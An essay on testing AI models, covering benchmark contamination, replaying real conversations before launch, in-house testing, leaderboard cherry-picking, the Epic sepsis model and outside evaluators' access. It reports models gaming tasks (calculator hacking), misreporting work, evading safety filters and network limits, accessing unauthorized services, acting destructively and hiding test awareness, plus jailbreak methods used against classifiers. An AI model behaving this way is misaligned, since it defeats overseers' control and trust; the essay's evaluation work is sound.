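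Xu and colleagues write that about half of the 31 models may have used the benchmarks' training questions, possibly by accident. Trask and colleagues cite this finding more confidently, as strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the models. Xu and colleagues' evidence on test questions is weaker. The clearest example is Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, which correctly continued every sampled fragment in 25 problems from the MATH test set. Another 2024 paper, *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, examined 35 open models on four benchmarks and also found a high risk of leakage in the Qwen family. All these models are now old, so although the results show that the problem was common, they don't show how common it is today.

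The method can also miss contamination. A model trained on both parts of a benchmark is equally familiar with both, so it shows no difference between them and may look clean. Changes in format can also hide contamination. The developer of Aquila2-34B had accidentally exposed it to the whole GSM8K test set, but the exact-match check missed this because the model kept writing "The answer is" where the original had a row of symbols. The probabilities a model gives to the benchmark's own wording would be a better clue, but an outsider who can only query the model usually can't measure them.

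### How much it raises scores

Researchers have to contaminate models on purpose to measure the effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

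With up to ten copies of the test in their training text, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to about the maximum. By my calculation from the set-up as I read it, 100 copies made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training text.

The gain came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04 percent, the same as without contamination. For the same number of copies, larger models gained more. More training on fresh text reduced the gain.

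With just one copy of the benchmark in its training data, almost every model predicted the benchmark's solutions better than the researchers projected it could after unlimited training on clean text. But one copy barely improved test scores, which require the model to write a whole solution without help. This evidence suggests that a developer that finds a single stray copy in its training data has a smaller problem than one that finds a hundred.

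The experiment's main limitation is that its models are so small they can hardly solve any competition maths, so the results can't show how memory and real ability combine in a frontier model. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their thresholds may shift in larger models.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how much contamination raises the scores of a model with some real ability. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 15,000 clean examples, and it averaged 42.5 percent on six benchmarks. A second version, trained on slightly fewer examples that included three full copies of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3 percent. That 10.8-point gain was more than half the gain from training on 80 times as much clean data. It ranged from nothing on one maths competition to 18 points on another.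 An accidental leak may have less effect than this deliberate, concentrated contamination, but a lead of a few points on a public benchmark is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Secret questions and fresh ones

Evaluators can reserve a test set to keep developers from training on it, but they reveal its questions to the developer when they send them through the developer's own interface. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42 percent of the research papers examined may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, because the terms of access did not rule out training on users' conversations. The total was 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The survey doesn't show that OpenAI trained on these samples, but the evaluators could no longer control how they were used.

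An evaluator can rely on a no-logging promise or a secure enclave to keep its test questions from leaking. It can also hold some questions back for the final version of the system, so that a leak during early testing doesn't expose the whole set. It should record which questions it has sent to whom.

Keeping a test secret also makes it harder to check. Readers can't see whether the questions are ambiguous or the answers wrong, so Rajore and colleagues propose letting an auditor inspect private test sets. Marking errors are easy to miss even in public tools. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program gave the MATH benchmark's reference solutions a score of only about 70 percent. Any tester can look for this kind of fault by first running the marking program on answers known to be correct.

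Fresh questions avoid old leaks. Xu and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from recent material and updating them regularly, for example with new exam questions. But this year's exam may be harder than last year's, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorized last year's answers. Fresh questions are also no longer safe from leaks once someone publishes them or sends them to a developer.

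An easier check is to change the numbers in some public questions and compare the model's scores on the two versions. If the changed questions are no harder but the model does much worse on them, it has probably memorised the originals. If the scores match, the tester can trust the original result more, although the developer may have trained the model on altered versions too.

Synthetic records can be easier to share than private ones. Hospital staff could read through real letters, list the contradictions and abbreviations they find, and put the same faults into fictitious records. Testing on these records would catch the problem with the two medication lists, but not a problem that nobody noticed in the real letters. If staff generate the records with a model trained on real ones, they also have to check that it hasn't copied a real patient's details.

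### Replaying real conversations before launch

OpenAI has tried to make its tests closer to real use by replaying old conversations with a new model, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They pick messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that point, and discard what followed. The new model then writes the next reply. Other models search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds to forecast how often each known kind will occur after launch. After launch, the team repeats the count on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

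The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and identifying information. The study left out business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with file attachments. The results are therefore least informative about a use like the hospital's, in which an organisation connects a model to its own documents.

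For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. It fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although it had updated its method after the model's release. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13.

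The replay did less well against a baseline that assumed nothing would change from the previous model. The replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. So it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

Its largest error was on calculator hacking. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the replay set-up and the live system, rather than a change in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

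Replaying one million old conversations will probably not reveal a disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million. It also won't reveal failures involving a new tool, because old conversations contain no requests for it. Developers still need tests that deliberately look for both kinds of failure.

OpenAI now uses the method in actual launches. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it forecast that the largest model in that family, Sol, would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07 percent of replies, up from 0.05 percent for GPT-5.5, and judged this acceptable. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2-fold. But it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method. Publishing forecasts makes a company more accountable only if it keeps the method stable long enough to compare them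 with what happened.

### When the system can act

Replaying a conversation is fairly simple if the model only writes text. If it also edits files or sends network requests, the tester has to recreate everything those actions touch, because letting the unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding system. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and past replies from real tools. It also had read-only access to network services. A judge, also a model, then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. When the second model had all these aids, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one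 49.5 percent of the time, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the aids, this happened only 11.6 percent of the time. The sessions came only from employees whose code the team could fully reconstruct, so customers' systems may be harder to imitate.

OpenAI has since applied the approach to its flagship model, Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

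### Testers without conversations of their own

Outside evaluators usually can't get a developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Replays of about 100,000 of these conversations predicted the real rates of misbehaviour for three recent models to within a factor of about three on average. In the replays, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use.

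The public data worked much less well for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting finished work. Errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. Most WildChat conversations are very short, and in 3 percent of the sample the user only said hello.

The hospital has no past conversations to replay because it hasn't launched the assistant, and WildChat contains few questions about discharge letters. It could instead take questions that patients have asked its telephone advice line, remove the identifying details, and pair them with de-identified letters. It should test the assistant on invented records first and fix the obvious faults, and only then run it on this more sensitive set, using machines the hospital controls. If it can't run the model on those machines, it needs an agreement with the supplier before sending any letters outside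 its own systems.

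## Testing inside the company: what it does well and what it leaves out

A company that tests its own model on its own machines needs no such agreement, because neither the model nor the test data leaves the company. Even developers that bring in outside testers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model (a system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model).

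### How a company runs its own test

An in-house test starts with a claim specific enough for a result to contradict, such as "The assistant gives dangerous dose advice on fewer than one letter in 200." "The assistant is safe" is too vague. Before anyone sees a score, the team sets the threshold at which it would hold back the launch. The hospital might decide that one dangerous answer in 600 letters is enough, because it takes about 600 letters with no dangerous answers to support a claim of fewer than one in 200.

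Developers mostly write their thresholds for severe harms in words. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

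Next the team picks a test set of harmless tasks that require skills similar to those for building a new weapon, because it can't ask a model to build one and wait to see whether it works. Anthropic's automated CB-2 tests of Opus 5 covered designing RNA sequences and making predictions about the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier.

The team also has to decide whether to test the finished model, a version without safeguards (which Anthropic calls "helpful-only"), or both. In a test of whether Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the finished model refused the tasks. The helpful-only result is more reassuring because it would still hold if someone found a way round the refusals.

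Anthropic generally tests several snapshots (checkpoints) of a model and bases the final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. People then have to interpret the results. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated chemical and biological tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, and it had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. Anthropic therefore concluded that Opus 5 did not reach CB-2 either, and launched it with the same protections as the older Opus 4.8.

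### What insiders can do

Staff can watch a model do real work before anyone else has it. While its employees were using Opus 5, Anthropic found through monitoring that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service it wasn't authorized to use. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of the replies that Anthropic monitored. An outside evaluator with a week of access would probably miss behavior this rare.

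Insiders can also look inside the model. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators with direct access to a frontier model's weights tend to be the developer's employees or others with close ties to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, shows what this access can reveal. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and its internal signals indicated that it recognised these actions as wrong as it took them. It also sometimes recognised that it was in a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning, so a black-box evaluator who relied on that reasoning would have missed it.

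A developer can also search its training data for test questions that have leaked into it, or for examples that caused unwanted behaviour in the model. Anthropic reviewed the training data of both models as part of assessing their behaviour.

Repairs are quicker when the people who find a fault work alongside the people who can fix it. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that some of their answers on child safety needed improvement. It largely solved these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, and left changes to training for future models. But a company that uses these models through the API writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't automatically get this fix.

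In-house testing also limits who could leak the unreleased model or the hazardous questions. The staff already have access to both, so nobody new needs to see them.

### A stake in the result

These same employees work for a company that earns money when the model launches. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI with cars, toys and medicines, whose makers can't simply certify their own products as safe, and objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. "Entirely" is slightly overstated, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not a vendor, tested Opus 5, although Anthropic could have refused.

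A developer may tune a model for a particular test to get a good score, as Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, shows. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. The Decoder reports that after users criticised Meta, the company acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised specifically for this leaderboard. The ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

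Developers can answer that a false claim would damage their reputation and might bring lawsuits, so they have good reason to test honestly. They can also point to in-house results that hurt their sales. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under thresholds it had written itself. The company's *Path to Astra* announced that only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

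I find this persuasive only for claims that outsiders can check. Meta's reputation suffered because ordinary users could try the public model and see that it performed worse than its score suggested. Few people could notice a similar gap in a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the questions are secret and the tested version never leaves the company.

### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

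A developer can also mislead people by choosing which of its genuine scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this worked on Chatbot Arena. The site's operator, LMArena, let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see how they scored, and keep the results private. From votes collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

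Outsiders own the leaderboard, so this was not strictly an in-house test, but the developer decided what to enter and which result the public would see, as it does with its own tests.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model then scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

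LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many variants as the site has room for. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores didn't really differ. That is true, but a company that may keep the higher of two scores still benefits when they differ only by luck.

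LMArena has a better case on how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote on the published model. It still promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every private score and strictly limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

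Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores. Trask and colleagues write that Meta published the top scorer, which is likely, but Singh and colleagues couldn't confirm it without those scores.

In an in-house test on a fixed set of questions, no new votes arrive to correct a lucky score, so the advantage stays. Its size is easy to estimate. Suppose a company has 27 variants that are all equally good, each able to answer half of all possible questions, and tests each one on its own random sample of 500. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score from the truth, is

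√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points.

Any one variant has only about a 2.3 percent chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47 percent. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about two standard errors, or roughly 4.5 points, above the true score. The company would then report 54.5 percent for a model whose true score is 50, even if it had recorded every result accurately.

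| Equally good variants tested | Average gain of the best, 500 questions each | Average gain of the best, 5,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 27 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |

The gain is smaller if all the variants answer the same 500 questions, because they will tend to get the same ones wrong and their scores will rise and fall together. If some variants really are better, only part of the top scorer's lead is luck, and picking it usually gives customers a better model too. LMArena is right that this is a good use of a benchmark, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose the winner. The company should test the winner once more, on questions that played no part in the choice, and publish that result.

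The same thing happens in safety tests. If the hospital tries ten versions of its assistant's instructions and reports the failure rate of the best one, that rate will probably be too low.

Developers can reply that they publish their methods. Anthropic, for example, states that its results for Opus 5 come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. This policy stops it from quietly picking the most flattering snapshot for each test, but readers also need to know how many prompts and settings the team tried on that snapshot.

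### Thresholds that bend

A company that writes its own threshold can also reinterpret it. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off on running influence campaigns, the score fell within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic qualified the result because the test appeared saturated (models score too close to the top for it to distinguish them) and relied on simulation. Both points may well be fair. But the team knew about the simulation before it ran the test, and if that was a reason to discount a high score, the team should have written it down then.

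Thresholds defined in words leave even more room for judgment. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Six weeks later, it cleared Opus 5 partly because Mythos 5 was stronger. A developer that keeps clearing models by comparing them with earlier close calls could approach its threshold without ever deciding that it had reached it.

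The owner can also change the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of one of its earlier system cards. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it, but the change makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its own rule.

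To its credit, Anthropic published its definitions and doubts, which made these criticisms possible. Developers also cite internal review, in which staff who didn't run the tests go through the results. This can catch errors and overconfident conclusions, particularly if the reviewers can delay the launch and don't report to whoever wants it. Both of Anthropic's system cards also include Claude's review of the behaviour assessment, which may find mistakes but is hardly independent.

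### The sepsis alarm

Internal reviewers are less likely to catch a mistaken assumption that everyone in the company shares. An unusually well-documented example comes from hospital software much simpler than a language model. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

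The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

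The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 percent, although it raised an alarm for 18 percent of all patients. Only 12 percent of the patients who set off an alarm went on to have sepsis. Hospitals want such a tool to find patients with sepsis whom doctors have not given antibiotics in time. The model found 183 of these patients, only 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

The two figures differ mainly because the teams defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated its start to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and a model that learns from clinicians' actions learns to predict sepsis they have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to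 that of the US public health authorities, and left out alarms that came after a clinician had acted.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and wasn't the one that mattered to patients. I think this makes the case especially useful, because Epic could have repeated its test any number of times, with honest staff and careful arithmetic, and got the same reassuring result. Working with a customer didn't expose the problem either. Epic had reported its figure jointly with a hospital group, University of Colorado Health, as Habib (2021) notes in an editorial on the study.

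Later work supported the criticism. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. But outside results for the first model vary from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so at least one study agreed with the top of Epic's range. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

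Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic said this definition had not existed when it developed the first model, and that hospitals had always been able to adjust the model to their own practice.

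*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients.

| | First model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Outside AUC | 0.63 at Michigan | 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems |
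| Epic's definition of sepsis | Billing codes, starting when a clinician acted | Sepsis-3 |
| Outside team's definition | Public health criteria, or diagnosis codes plus clinical signs | Sepsis-3 |

This time, the outside figures supported Epic's in-house figure. They may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the hospitals were already using the alarms, which could have influenced whom the doctors treated for sepsis. The model also still raised many false alarms. With the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The required alarm threshold ranged from a risk score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

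### Nothing to repeat

Epic's figure for the revised model was about right, but hospitals had little way of knowing that. Even the researchers got the figure from two Epic employees, in a video meeting in February 2025. By that August, 95 health organisations were using the revised model and more than 100 still had the original.

Frontier developers publish far more than this. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to over 300 pages. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information about frontier models rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The paper accepts that some details should stay confidential, since publishing a set of weapons questions would be reckless. But a company can keep a test secret and still record it well enough for someone it trusts to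 repeat it later.

### What to write down

Two revisions from 2026 show why such a record is worth keeping. Sixteen days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected its description of a benchmark called BenchCAD, which had included a change to the marking that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. An outsider who followed the original description would have marked the answers differently and perhaps wondered why the scores didn't match. Nearly three weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) noted in its system card that it had updated some of its behaviour tests, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model will need to know which version of the tests each score came from.

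The following is about the least an in-house team should keep.

| What to keep | What a later checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The claim, the threshold and the planned number of runs, dated before the first run | See whether anyone moved the threshold |
| The exact checkpoint, system prompt, filters, tools and scaffolding | Repeat the test on the same system, and compare it with the launched one |
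| The questions, reference answers and marking program, with version numbers | Mark the old answers again |
| The definition of a failure, and who chose it | Ask a doctor, or another outside expert, whether it is the right one |
| Every run with its full output, including those that crashed or that the team abandoned | Find out what the published score leaves out |
| Every variant, prompt and setting the team tried | Estimate how much of the best score is luck |
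| The reviewers' objections, the final decision and who made it | See whether anyone had noticed the problem |
| The changes that would make the result out of date | Tell whether it still applies |

The last row follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

The company could rewrite the record afterwards. To guard against this, it can compute a hash of the test plan, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the file, and send it to an outsider before the first run. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan, but if the company later has to produce the file, the outsider can check that it is the original. The hash can't prove that the team recorded every run, so it also helps if the testing software automatically saves each run where the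 launch team can't delete it.

The hospital needs a much simpler process. Its staff could write a one-page plan and email it to the patients' group before testing starts, then keep the letters, answers and marks in a restricted folder controlled by the hospital's data protection officer. If a patient later gets a wrong dose from the assistant, someone can look up whether the test included a letter like theirs and what the staff counted as a correct answer.

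## Bringing in outside evaluators

An in-house record is most useful when someone with no stake in the launch can examine it. Outside evaluators can do that and also run their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists three reasons to bring them in: to confirm what the developer has found, to check it by an independent method, and to supply expertise the company lacks. The developer should say which of these it wants, because the jobs differ. An evaluator confirming a result needs the company's questions and marking program, while a specialist in viruses needs time to write new questions. Confirming a result also doesn't show that anyone has looked for new dangers.

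### Agreeing the terms

The two sides should settle the terms in writing before the test, while neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in outside evaluators. They need expertise, including knowledge of how tests go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also need independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports two more conditions from the same announcement. Evaluators need enough access to learn how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, and they need freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic doesn't yet meet the publishing condition in every case, since the evaluators with the least access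 need its approval before they publish.

The next step is to set the scope, which works best as a claim that the evaluator can try to refute. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion (covert work against their developer's intentions) during internal use, and a single confirmed attempt would refute that claim.

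The agreement should also say what access and information the evaluator will get, and for how long. That period should start on the day the evaluator's accounts work, so that login problems don't shorten the testing. The simplest payment is a fixed fee that doesn't depend on what the evaluator finds.

Evaluators' right to publish needs the most care. A developer can fairly ask to see a draft, correct errors and remove details that would help an attacker. It may also want time to fix a fault before anyone describes it in public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such time. Without a deadline, though, a developer can block publication by asking for more time.

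Publication dates also determine who can use the results. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published the results on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the rollout began. OpenAI may have had them in time for its launch decision, but the first customers could not have read them.

The hospital with the discharge-letter assistant could ask university pharmacists to test it. The hospital might limit the contract to dose advice, give the pharmacists a copy of the assistant with its real instructions and filters, and pay half the fee at the start and half on delivery. The pharmacists would send their report to the hospital's board and the patients' group on the same day. If the contract leaves out the appointments system, they should say so in the report, or patients may think the pharmacists approved the whole product.

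Companies and evaluators can base such terms on AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. As Charnock and colleagues describe the standard, evaluators should get enough technical access to assess the property they are testing. Where relevant, they should also get the system prompt, information about the training process and data, the developer's earlier test results, and its list of known weaknesses. If customers will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to as well.

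AEF-1 leaves the two sides to decide how much access is "sufficient". The standard also comes from evaluators, who would benefit from it. According to NPR, the chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates models. That is a reason to read the standard's requirements critically, although evaluators are also most likely to know what they lacked in earlier tests. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters.

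### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each combines access to the model with information about it and a period of time, and each includes everything in the level below.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Tests this permits | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries to several checkpoints and a safeguards-off version, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the filters. The system prompt, an outline of the training topics, the design of the safeguards, and brief statements about in-house results. At least 20 business days. | Standard question sets, known attacks, comparisons with filters on and off | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
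| AL2, grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's own examples, the probabilities of possible replies, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses. Details of the in-house test methods and the tools. At least 20 business days. | Training that brings out hidden abilities, estimates of rare replies, attacks that the evaluator refines against the filters | A large jump in ability |
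| AL3, white-box | The model's internal signals and the means to change them, and full access to the filters. Complete in-house reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. More than 20 business days. | Searches for concealed abilities or deliberate underperformance, checks of the developer's own results | A step change in ability, or a launch that depends on the result |

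Even the safeguards-off version in AL1 may fail at a task only because the evaluator hasn't found the right prompt. With AL2, the evaluator can check for this by training the model on examples of similar tasks and testing it again. If the model then succeeds, it probably already had most of the ability, provided that the examples did not teach it the answers.

AL3 is most useful when the model may be behaving well only because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could find no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed frontier model. The evidence that these methods work comes mostly from open models, which anyone can inspect.

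More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples for a precise estimate, which saves time. But an evaluator who can only send prompts will still find it hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even if they know everything in the training data. Similarly, a team with three days to read a thousand pages of internal reports will get little from them.

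These levels can also be used to interpret the European Commission's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it exactly. A company can meet the requirement through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They regard AL1 as the minimum for a frontier model and consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

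The match is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and some of it rests on inference. For example, the code requires companies to give outsiders the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning, for monitoring after launch. The researchers conclude that evaluators probably need the same access before launch, because the cost and the security risk are similar. That is sensible, but they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement, and a company's lawyers could read it differently.

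"Best practice" also means what providers already accept as good practice, so the standard stays low if they all give outsiders little access. AL1's time requirement is at least stricter than developers' usual practice. AL2 has the opposite weakness, because it may go beyond what any developer has done. Each of its parts has a precedent, but the precedents come from different companies on different occasions, so they don't show that any evaluator has had all the parts together.

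### When the two sides' results disagree

An outside evaluator needs to know whether the developer's own test results agree with the evaluator's findings. Charnock and colleagues report that METR obtained a formal statement, or attestation, from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. They class such yes-or-no statements as the minimal level of disclosure about in-house tests.

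An attestation is cheap and reveals no secrets, and it does have some value. Suppose METR had thought there was a 10 percent chance that a developer was holding contrary results. Suppose also that a developer with such results would sign anyway one time in five, while one without them would always sign. After the signature, the chance of contrary results falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 percent.

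When a developer attests that its internal results do not contradict an evaluator's, the benefit depends on how reluctant the company would be to sign a false statement, so a named executive's signature gives more assurance than an email. But a developer that never ran a comparable test can also sign truthfully. A better attestation would list the relevant in-house tests, with dates and checkpoints, and show which ones agreed with the evaluator's results. The evaluator could then ask to see one or two at random.

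When results conflict, the two sides should first check that they tested the same thing. They may have used different checkpoints, or one side's tools may have crashed. If the difference remains, they can rerun the disputed tasks together and have someone else mark the answers without knowing whose they are. In the hospital's case, a pharmacist from neither team could mark 20 disputed answers about doses. If the two sides still disagree about what the results mean, the report can include both interpretations.

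Evaluators also need a way to resolve disputes about access or redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one. Transluce first takes a complaint to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee. This lets evaluators appeal a stubborn manager's decision, but everyone who can settle the dispute still belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

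### What outsiders have found

Government testers have found serious faults that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the American and British testing bodies on its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get round a model's refusals. The testers tried several versions of the filters, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released.

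The testers found that adding false context to a harmful request could get it past a filter. They also got harmful requests through by disguising them or splitting them into parts that looked innocent. One technique worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. The testers also built an automated system that gradually turned a weak attack into a strong one.

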